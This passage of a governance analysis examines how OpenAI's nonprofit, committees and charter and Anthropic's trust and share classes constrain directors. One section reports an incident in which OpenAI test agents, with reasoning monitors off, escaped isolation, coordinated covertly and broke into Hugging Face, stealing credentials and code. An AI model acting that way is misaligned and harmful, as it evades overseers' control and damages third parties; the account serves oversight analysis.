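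It is also unclear what the rule covers. Not For Private Gain (2026) complained that OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety or security issue. Releasing a model that can break into computer networks must be one, but it is unclear whether cutting the safety team's budget is. In its earlier *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the campaign regretted that the rule did not expressly cover other decisions in which commercial interests might conflict with the mission, such as lobbying.

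Outside that class, OpenAI's directors balance three interests, as directors of any other public benefit corporation do. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes this as a requirement to consider "the broader interests of all stakeholders". The statute requires them to consider a narrower group, the people the company *materially* affects.

OpenAI needs the written approval of its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, to amend the article that states its mission. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents. Notice alone does not give the attorney general a veto, and state law determines what the office could do in those three weeks, according to the Grunin Center for Law and Social Entrepreneurship's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law*. Still, OpenAI cannot change its mission as quietly as Anthropic changed its purpose clause.

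### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, while it was still a nonprofit. The Charter has four principles: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and a cooperative orientation. Its most definite promise is that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter's example of a trigger is a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years. OpenAI said it worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for adequate precautions.

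This promise is unusual because keeping it would require OpenAI to do something specific and very expensive. But the Charter gives nobody except OpenAI the power to decide whether a rival is close enough and has good enough values. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that it still held to the promise and to describe what it had done to prepare.

According to the campaign's 2025 statement, the promise is not in the certificate and would have to be there to bind the company legally. The restructuring agreements give the Charter some force, though the two states worded their conditions differently. Under Delaware's condition, the company uses the Charter's principles to carry out the mission, according to Delaware News. The California Attorney General obtained a commitment to publish the Charter and describe it as the principles the company "will use". If the company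 kept the Charter on its website but ignored it, it would have a better defence in California than in Delaware.

Neither state lists a change to the Charter among the changes that require advance notice. The agreements identify the Charter by the address of a page on OpenAI's website, so it is unclear what would happen if OpenAI rewrote the page.

The rest of the Charter is broad enough to justify opposite decisions. In early 2026 the US Department of War offered Anthropic and OpenAI similar contracts that gave it wide discretion over how to use their models. Anthropic refused because it wanted protections against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI signed a deal that it said had stronger guardrails. The Grunin Center for Law and Social Entrepreneurship observed that OpenAI could cite both "broadly distributed benefits" and "cooperative orientation" to support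 working with the government. OpenAI could have cited long-term safety if it had refused.

### The removal of "safely"

American nonprofits describe their mission each year in a tax filing, Form 990. These descriptions record how an organisation presents itself, but they do not change its legal purpose. Gioino (2026) reproduced the wording from OpenAI's filings in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*.

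| Tax year | Stated aim | Mention of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole, and share plans and capabilities openly | Help the world build "safe AI technology" |
| 2018–2019 | The same, without the promise of openness | The same |
| 2020 | The same, without "as a whole" | The same |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | OpenAI itself will "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
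| 2022–2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | The same, plus "safely" |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | None |

OpenAI released the 2024 filing in November 2025, just after the restructuring. Gioino wrote that every earlier filing had included the word "safely", but in the texts reproduced it appears only for 2022 and 2023. Versions before those referred to safe technology instead, and the 2024 version contains neither wording.

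Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed the change. He argued that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of safety, and that its boards would be hard to hold accountable for safety if neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's mentioned it. OpenAI had already explained the change when it announced the restructuring. It said it had rephrased the mission "to serve the same goal" and planned to achieve the mission mainly by trying to build safe AGI and share the benefits. It still says online that the mission requires progress on safety.

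OpenAI has the stronger case on the narrow legal point. Before the restructuring, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quoted the nonprofit's legal purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", which does not include the word "safely". The 2024 filing seems to have made the tax description match that purpose, so it probably removed no duty.

Ebrahim's worry about accountability is harder to answer. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, which does not mention safety. A director who wanted to hold back a dangerous model and another who wanted to release it for its medical uses could both cite the mission in support. The Week's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026) also listed conditions designed to promote safety. One gives a Foundation committee the power to halt a release, which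 probably does more for safety than the word "safely" did.

The 2024 filing also dropped the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had been there since 2016. Its removal attracted less attention than that of "safely", but it was the only part of the old description that showed which interest came first.

### How long xAI's commitment lasted

A developer can drop its legal status as well as a phrase from its founding documents. xAI's registered purpose as a Nevada benefit corporation was "to advance human scientific discovery and deepen understanding of the universe", according to the Future of Life Institute. The company had given up that status by May 2024, little more than a year after its founding.

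Few people noticed when xAI gave up its status as a Nevada benefit corporation. The institute's 2025 comparison of AI companies still listed it as one about a year later. Ordinary users and investors, who follow these companies less closely than the institute does, had little chance of noticing. A company may not announce such a change, so anyone relying on the status should check the state's current records.

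Nothing suggests that xAI needed the agreement of anyone beyond its own directors and stockholders to change its purpose. OpenAI needs the Foundation's approval to change its mission, and at Anthropic a proposal would have to pass a board whose majority the trust elects. At both companies, the people who must consent owe their position to the mission, though either arrangement could fail, particularly if those people have come to share the company's commercial aims.

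### Where users and safety staff appear

Delaware's law names investors directly, and both companies name humanity. The clauses on directors' duties don't mention users or safety staff, who are covered only if they qualify as people the company materially affects. A user probably qualifies if a model deceives them about its work, as does a researcher if the company fires them for objecting to a launch. The directors must then weigh that person's interests, but they may decide that other interests matter more.

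Users have one partial exception. In its agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI promised to continue measures "to mitigate risks to teens and others". This commitment names a group and requires some action, but does not specify how much. Safety staff have no equivalent, and their firmer protections come from employment contracts and laws that apply to any company. The table combines each certificate's terms with the balancing duty in section 365(a).

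| Constituency | Anthropic's certificate (2026) | OpenAI's certificate (2025) | OpenAI Charter (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Financial interests, weighed against the other two interests | The same, but excluded on safety and security issues | No promise |
| Users | Weighed only as people "materially affected" | The same, but only as part of humanity on safety and security issues | Only as part of humanity |
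| The public | Named as "humanity", and weighed where materially affected | Named as "all of humanity", whose benefit is the sole consideration on safety and security issues | Broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, and the promise to stop competing |
| Safety staff | Weighed only as people "materially affected" | The same, but only as part of humanity on safety and security issues | Only as part of humanity |

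## OpenAI: nonprofit control under agreements with two attorneys general

The duties in OpenAI's certificate fall on its directors, whom the OpenAI Foundation chooses. The Foundation, the nonprofit that started as OpenAI in 2015, now controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that trains the models and sells ChatGPT.

Under a plan that OpenAI announced in December 2024, the nonprofit would have lost this control and become a minority stockholder that funded work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. In October 2025 California signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware issued a statement that it did not object. These two documents, which make up the restructuring agreements, contain nearly the same conditions. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries,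 who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

### How the Foundation controls the company

The Foundation controls the PBC through Class N shares, which give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and let it remove them at any time. Other stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to the advocacy campaign Not For Private Gain. When the Foundation's ordinary shares made up 26% of the stock, removing a director it supported would have taken about 90% of the other stockholders' votes, assuming one vote per share. The Foundation would then have chosen the replacement.

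Under the memorandum signed by the California Attorney General (2025), the PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to sell the business, change its governance guidelines or create most new kinds of shares that could vote on directors. These rights last only while the Foundation keeps its Class N stock, which the Foundation's board may give up. Giving it up would presumably count as a change of control, which requires advance notice to the state.

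OpenAI reported that the Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, when Microsoft held roughly 27%. At the end of 2025, the Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that a large funding round in March 2026 may have cut the stake to about 22%. A later round valued the company at $1.25 trillion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. At that price, a 22% stake would be worth around $275 billion.

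Unlike Anthropic's trust, the Foundation depends on the company it oversees for almost all its wealth. The money goes to charity, not to the Foundation's directors. Taylor, who chairs both boards, presents the link as an advantage because the Foundation can give more if the company is more successful. But the link also gives the Foundation a reason not to delay an important model, since a delay could cost it billions of dollars it had hoped to spend on curing diseases.

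The rights to further shares may add to this pressure. They include a warrant that gives the Foundation significant additional equity if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and more equity the further the price exceeds that level. Suppose a cautious strategy is certain to multiply the price by eight, while a faster one has an even chance of multiplying it by 15 or leaving it unchanged. Both multiply the price by eight on average, so an ordinary stockholder indifferent to risk would have no reason to prefer either. But only the faster strategy gives the warrant a chance of paying out. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this incentive could bias decisions about releasing models.

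### The committee that can stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, which keeps it formally separate from the company. It oversees the company's safety and security practices in developing and releasing models. It can require safeguards or halt a release even when a model falls within the company's own risk thresholds, so managers cannot overcome the committee's objection just by showing that they followed their safety framework.

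A contract between the Foundation and the PBC is supposed to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. When Not For Private Gain reviewed the arrangements in September 2026, OpenAI had published neither this contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Outsiders therefore know that the committee has a veto, but not which decisions must come before it. The campaign asked, for example, whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

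The mission-only rule for safety and security issues covers everything the committee's members do in that role, so once the committee takes up a subject, they should not consider investors' returns. This gives a lot of power to whoever decides what reaches the committee.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the committee and may not sit on the PBC's board. He can observe all meetings of that board and its committees, and must receive the information its directors regularly receive and anything else they are told about safety and security. This right to information is broad but depends on what managers tell the directors, so the clause does not entitle Kolter to hear about a problem that staff discover but nobody reports to the directors.

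### Who can enforce the conditions

California's memorandum is a signed agreement between the attorney general and the nonprofit. The Superior Court in San Francisco settles disputes about it, and neither side can end it alone. It sets no fines for a breach, so the state would have to ask the court for a remedy. It gives users, safety staff and the public no right to sue under it.

The attorneys general can also use their general powers over charities. Not For Private Gain argues that they could intervene if the Foundation's directors failed to remove PBC directors who undermined the mission, or if the committee released a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The attorneys general would have to show that the Foundation's directors had failed in their duty, which is harder than showing that the company had missed a deadline. The table applies this reading to the main conditions.

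| Condition | Who can act on a breach | How |
|---|---|---|
| PBC directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues | The Foundation, then the attorneys general | The Foundation can remove the directors; the attorneys general can challenge its failure to do so |
| The committee can require safeguards or halt a release | The committee and the Foundation, then the attorneys general | The committee can withhold approval and the Foundation can enforce the contract; the attorneys general can challenge a failure to act |
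| At least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, stay off the PBC's board | The attorneys general | Court action, though only the Foundation can fill the seat |
| The PBC gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge | The Foundation | If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides what it needs |
| The PBC publishes a report on its progress at least once a year | The attorneys general | Court action |
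| The Foundation gives notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | The attorneys general | They can ask for more information, hire experts at the Foundation's expense and go to court |

The attorneys general can directly enforce the conditions that an outsider could check most easily, such as a requirement to produce a report. The two conditions that matter most to safety depend first on the Foundation's directors using their powers. If they do not, the attorneys general need evidence from inside OpenAI to show that the directors should have.

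The memorandum gives California some ways to get that evidence. Senior managers of the PBC must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of one of the Foundation's board committees twice a year. OpenAI must help set the agenda and provide timely information about its operations. The 21-day notice period for major changes does not begin until the state has all the material facts. A change to the Safety and Security Committee's authority, however, requires only "advance notice" of unspecified length.

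### What advocates could confirm after ten months

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain went through 20 conditions and rated OpenAI's compliance with each. The campaign's lawyers and policy specialists have argued for stronger nonprofit control since 2025, so they had every reason to look for breaches. Their ratings were as follows:

| Rating | Number of conditions |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
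| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain, or not yet due | 3 |

The campaign found no condition that OpenAI had plainly broken, but it could confirm full compliance with only five. Most of these were simple, such as keeping the headquarters in California and the OpenAI Charter online. It presumed compliance with eight others, including regular meetings with the attorneys general, because it had found no sign of a breach. OpenAI had not yet published its first annual report, which was not due for several weeks. The campaign rated OpenAI potentially noncompliant with three conditions, which concerned basing safety decisions only on the mission, resources for the Foundation, and an independent majority on the PBC's board.

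### Two boards with nearly the same members

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board. They are supposed to act solely for the mission when they meet as the Foundation's board, but to balance it against investors' interests on most subjects when they meet as the PBC's. The memorandum requires them to take annual training in the difference, provided by the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

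OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to "avoid fragmented governance". This defense has some merit, because directors who attend the PBC's meetings learn what it is doing, while a separate board might learn about it mainly from the managers it was supposed to check.

But the overlap weakens the Foundation's most important power, which is to remove the PBC's directors if they neglect the mission. Most of the people voting on a removal would be judging themselves. Not For Private Gain argues that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the PBC, the Foundation's power would be "effectively meaningless" as a check on them. It would mostly protect them from large stockholders such as Microsoft. That is close to the loss of accountability that Bebchuk and Tallarita warned of.

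The agreements required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. When the Foundation added two directors in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, both also joined the PBC's board. The Foundation met the requirement on 9 September by appointing Paul Christiano, who led work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems follow human intentions and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. According to the Foundation's announcement, Christiano also joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the PBC's board.

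*OpenAI Report Card*, a website where advocates graded OpenAI's first year under the agreements, says the company acted "at the last minute" and did the bare minimum. The criticism of the timing is a little harsh, because the appointment came seven weeks before the deadline. OpenAI did do the minimum in number of directors, since the agreements required two who served only the Foundation and it now has exactly two.

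The two states also worded the requirement differently. Delaware asked for two Foundation directors who do not sit on the PBC's board, which is now the case. California's memorandum says that "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter will serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" meant already serving in October 2025, one of the shared directors should have left the PBC's board, and appointing a newcomer met Delaware's condition but not California's. OpenAI itself had described the change as a director's "transition", which fits this reading. The *Report Card* nevertheless treats the requirement as met.

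A newcomer was probably the better choice anyway. In 2025 Not For Private Gain had asked for a new, independent director with expertise in overseeing safety, and Christiano fits that description better than most of those already available. He has warned that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". But Christiano has one of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board and no vote on the PBC's.

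### Directors who do business with OpenAI

Some of the shared directors also have commercial reasons to want OpenAI to do well. Not For Private Gain counted six with business ties to OpenAI or its market, all of whom sit on both boards:

- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has invested in several of its partners and suppliers;
- Bret Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots using OpenAI's models;
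- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer;
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres;
- David Vélez runs Nubank, a customer;
- Robin Vince runs BNY, another customer.

Altman's holdings have attracted the most attention. He has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. The website also describes a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the restructuring. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all owned shares in Cerebras. The advocates call this part of a pattern of self-dealing, and a U.S. House committee has opened an investigation into Altman's dealings.

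The shareholdings gave the three a motive to favour Cerebras, but they don't prove that OpenAI paid too much or that the three arranged the deal. To judge either, an outsider would need to know who took part in the decision, what they disclosed and what other suppliers offered.

The agreements require a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, meaning that they are not employees and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. Altman is the only employee on the PBC's board. If the ties of the other five directors on the list disqualified them too, only three of the nine would be independent and OpenAI would be in breach. However, the agreements let the PBC's board decide which relationships matter. A bank that buys software from OpenAI may have little reason to protect the company, whereas a start-up that builds its product on OpenAI's models has much more.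 When the campaign published its review, OpenAI had not explained how the board judged its directors' ties.

### Who does the Foundation's oversight

The Foundation was tiny for most of its recent history. Its reported expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after OpenAI set up its for-profit business, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. They included heads of life sciences and philanthropy, a chief financial officer and a director of operations, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, took charge of a programme on AI resilience, which includes work on model safety. The Foundation was still looking for an executive director.

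None of these jobs, as described, is to check the PBC's decisions. In September Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to oversight, which left the Safety and Security Committee's work to part-time directors. Taylor gave similar evidence in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's case against OpenAI. Asked about staff for safety research, Taylor called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

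The advocates' complaint that this may breach the agreements is weaker than it looks. The *Report Card* says that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource its committee properly, but the memorandum contains no such requirement. It requires the PBC to provide whatever the Foundation reasonably needs, without payment, and gives the Foundation's board the final say on what that is. If the committee has no staff because nobody asked for any, the PBC has met its obligation and the Foundation is at fault.

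The committee could also use the PBC's employees, and OpenAI might not announce that it had. Those employees would help with technical questions, but their careers would still depend on the company they were checking. A small permanent staff that reported to Kolter would be safer, and the memorandum already lets the Foundation demand one.

The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $7.6 million in 2024 and $41 million in 2025, and in March 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion over the following year. That minimum is less than 1% of its holdings, while American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% a year. Critics have reason to complain that the giving is slow, but even a very generous Foundation could fail to oversee the company.

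### Two requests to delay models

When the restructuring closed in October 2025, Robert Weissman of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He argued that there was no evidence the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). His argument overlooked the board's brief dismissal of Altman in 2023, but advocates of nonprofit control could point to little else at the time.

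Kolter testified at the Musk trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," as quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said the committee's questions before its final review had caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

This makes it hard to argue that the committee merely approves whatever managers propose. But the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long, or why. The committee already existed in 2024, so it is unclear whether both requests came after October 2025. Managers' lack of resistance might mean that they respect the committee, or that it asked only for delays they could easily accept. A dispute over an expensive delay would be more informative, but OpenAI has not described one. It is also unclear whether the committee had any part in the decision to cancel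 GPT-6.1 Astra.

### The Hugging Face incident

The committee's hardest known test involved unreleased OpenAI models. In July 2026, agents that had escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Around 700 of them took part in the attack, which lasted a weekend. They stole Hugging Face's internal credentials, copied some of its private code, and also got into OpenAI's own research systems.

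Not For Private Gain assembled a chronology from OpenAI's disclosures, press reports and an outside investigation. It shows that OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the tests:

- In May, a team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance.
- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required".
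- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which it had also reported to law enforcement. OpenAI had not realised that its own models were responsible.
- On 21 July, OpenAI announced that they were.

OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning were not running during these tests, and has called the incident a potential "warning shot" about losing control of AI. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into other organisations' systems, so OpenAI's structure cannot be the whole explanation. The advocates argue that OpenAI's case was the most serious of the three, partly because so many agents worked together and partly because the company noticed the problem early and failed to fix it.

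The committee's power to halt a release would not have prevented this attack, because the models were still in testing. But its authority also covers safety practices during development, and it can require safeguards, so it could have insisted on working monitors or stronger isolation before the tests resumed on 7 July. To do so, it would have needed to know about the earlier warnings.

Nobody outside OpenAI has established whether it did. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee the investigation, but by September it had not said what the committee had heard before the attack. If members knew about the warnings in June and let the tests continue, they misjudged the danger. If managers never told them, the problem is how information reaches the committee, and new members would not fix it. Kolter's right to see what the PBC's directors see would not have helped if the warnings had stayed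 with the staff who ran the tests.

Not For Private Gain cites the incident as a reason to suspect that OpenAI has not followed the mission-only rule. The incident is better evidence of poor safety practice than of a breach of that rule, because the rule governs what directors may consider and employees made the known decisions. A director who thought only about the mission could also have underestimated the agents. Proving a breach would require showing that directors knew about the danger and let the tests continue for the sake of revenue or speed. The advocates have a stronger case when they ask for records of what the committee knew and decided.

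The *OpenAI Report Card* connects the incident to the loss of safety teams. It says OpenAI has dismantled four since the restructuring, including its Preparedness team shortly before the attack. But the closures it describes span roughly two years, so some came before the agreements. The Preparedness team's closure is more relevant, but the website does not show that the team would have caught the problem.

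California's attorney general announced an investigation into the incident in September 2026, according to the *Report Card*. At the memorandum's regular meetings, the state can also ask Kolter's colleagues and OpenAI's managers when the committee first learned of the warnings. The memorandum doesn't require either side to publish the answer.

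## Anthropic: a board shared between a trust and the founders

At OpenAI, one nonprofit can remove every director of the company. Anthropic splits that power between its seven founders, who have a large financial stake, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has none. Neither can fill a majority of the board's seats without the other's cooperation.

The arrangement took its present form with Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026, the largest on record. The company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued its outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal.

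### What the trust is for

Most trusts exist for particular people, such as a widow and her children. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows to serve an aim rather than particular people. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who drafted the design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust's purpose matches the company's, so the trustees must see that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. A trustee who ignored investors' returns would depart from that purpose, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's directors are supposed to act solely for OpenAI's mission.

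The trust is meant to have five voting trustees, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five in 2023 after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, though they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees receive no shares. Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that the trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and often attend board meetings.

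Anthropic must give the trustees advance notice of certain decisions that could materially affect the business. The trustees can also request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid work whose cost clearly exceeds its benefit. Anthropic's trustees depend more on knowing what to ask for than Kolter does at OpenAI, because he automatically receives whatever that company's directors regularly receive.

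If the trustees neglect their duties, the company can enforce the trust, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention no such right for users or the public. The people the trust is meant to protect would therefore find it harder than investors to take the trustees to court.

### Why Anthropic wanted a trust and a founders' share

Anthropic explained its reasons for the trust in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* in 2023. Customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate with a company, but the general public cannot charge it for the harm it does. Only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, who often own stock themselves, and becoming a public benefit corporation does not make directors answer to anyone else. The trust was meant to remedy this by eventually having most directors chosen by people who gain nothing from a higher share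 price. Anthropic wanted the trustees to make sure that its leaders had reason, for instance, to test models for catastrophic risks even when that delayed a release. It did not expect them to intervene in ordinary business.

Anthropic also wanted to avoid a crisis like the one at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and took him back five days later. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, assured worried investors and clients that this could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, a spokesperson said the trust could not remove the chief executive even once it had chosen most of the board. But directors can dismiss a chief executive even if the people who elected them cannot. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic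 while it was designing the trust, thought a repeat was possible.

The founders' extra votes came much later. Anthropic published seven drafts of its prospectus, and the first contained no founders' share, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Years of fundraising had reduced the stake of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, to roughly 2%, and the other founders each own about as much. Without extra votes, they would have had little protection from outside shareholders after the listing. Anthropic justifies the extra votes by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

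The founders' share also protects the trust from outside investors. If the founders oppose a change, everyone else together has only 49.9% of the ordinary vote.

### Five classes of shares

The prospectus gives each class a different mix of votes and financial rights.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; the founders also own some | One vote per share on general matters | Yes |
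| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's public benefit fund | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes "Class T" directors | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few special matters | None |

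Class N keeps some very large holders out of ordinary votes. Amazon and Google each had stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Their Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when they sell them to an unaffiliated buyer. The public benefit fund holds almost 5% of the company through a subsidiary. Because it holds Class N shares, Anthropic's managers can't use that stake to influence elections.

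Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity, according to thezvi, a newsletter that reviewed the prospectus in detail. Employees who have given up more of their financial interest therefore have more say.

### Seven seats on the board

Reports differ on how many of the seven directors the trust elects. The Tech Portal puts the number at four, as did The Straits Times in September, after Reuters had seen an early version of the filing. According to an Associated Press report on the later public filing, carried by Boston 25 News, the trust elects three directors outright and has a limited say over another.

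| Seat | Who fills it |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | The trust alone |
| 4: Dario Amodei | Class A and Class F holders, so the founders decide |
| 5: Daniela Amodei | The same |
| 6: a director not yet named in September | The same |
| 7 | The trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent |

The trust's seats can be counted as either four or three. The prospectus says the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who form a majority of the board, so that class has four seats. "Generally" leaves room for an exception, and thezvi also found one of the four seats "trickier" than the rest. The trust can fill or empty only three seats on its own, so three is the better measure of its power in a dispute.

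The founders are expected to control the nominating committee, whose consent is needed to appoint or remove the seventh director, the trust's fourth. Daniela Amodei can sit on that committee only because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company, so that power has helped a founder gain a say over who fills the seat.

The trust's majority was fragile even before the listing. On 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had joined the board and that directors appointed by the trust were now a majority. Jay Kreps, another trust appointee, left on 22 May, leaving the six remaining directors evenly split between trust appointees and others. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who worked this out, thought Anthropic had probably counted Daniela Amodei as a trust appointee to reach the majority.

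### If the trust and the founders disagree

Suppose the trustees believe Anthropic is about to release a dangerous model, but the founders want to go ahead. The trustees cannot stop the release, because they can only choose directors and give advice. They can question the directors and, if the answers are poor, replace three of them. The new directors would owe their duties to the company and could disagree with the trustees. Even if all three agreed with the trustees, they would need a fourth vote to halt the release or dismiss the chief executive.

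The seventh director would probably have to cast that vote. The trustees could not replace this person without the committee's consent, and the founders apparently could not do so without the trust. The seventh director may therefore be the hardest to remove, which might encourage independent judgment. If the seat became empty and the two sides could not agree on a successor, the other six directors could split evenly. A tie would usually favour the managers, since the board needs a majority to overrule them.

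Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trust can hold Anthropic accountable only up to a point. Trustees who disagree with the directors must go to the trouble of removing them, he said, and "may not be able to remove a majority".

Anthropic's trustees do not sit on the board they oversee, unlike most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors. They can therefore judge the board's directors more independently, but they have less power to act on what they find.

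### If public shareholders object

Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, whose percentage of the vote stays the same no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reported a warning in the prospectus that buyers of Class A shares cannot change the result of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

Each of the seven founders has one vote in Founder LLC, and any four can normally decide how to use the Class F share. If they cannot reach a majority, the share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. This would leave the decision to the other shareholders. In a yes-or-no vote with all seven founders taking part, it could happen only if someone abstained.

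The founders would also lose a great deal of money if Anthropic failed, though other people own most of the company. Their holdings at the end of September, as Financial Express listed them, add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some stock options. That is roughly 13% of the company's outstanding shares, worth about $141 billion at the offer price.

Shareholders who dislike the founders' decisions can sell, and those with large enough holdings can sue. The trustees might also side with them, because the trust's purpose includes investors' financial interests. For example, if the founders enriched themselves at the company's expense, the trustees could replace three directors who had let it happen.

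### If the founders and employees turn against the trust

The trust can lose its powers without the trustees' consent. When Anthropic created it in 2023, it let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust's powers, in case the experiment went wrong. The required majority was to grow as the trust gained power.

The founders' 50.1% would not be enough for such a vote, but thezvi concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Class E contributes to this by giving employees votes on special matters that they would not have in an ordinary election.

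The required majority has been reported as 85%, but this is unconfirmed. Neither Anthropic nor Morley and colleagues gave a number in 2023, and the company has since rewritten its certificate. Readers can check the figure against the certificate that took effect at the listing. If it were 85%, and votes counted as they do on ordinary matters, the founders would need about 70% of everyone else's votes. Class E votes would change that share.

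Employees might well side with the founders, who run the company they work for. In 2023, OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity, joined the campaign to bring Altman back. But Anthropic's employees could also refuse to side with the founders, and those who have pledged the most to charity have less to gain personally from weakening the trust. Class E therefore gives safety staff who have made pledges a small formal say in whether the trust keeps its powers.

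### When the founders lose control

The founders' control has no expiry date. It starts to end when Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 consecutive days. After a 450-day transition period, Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

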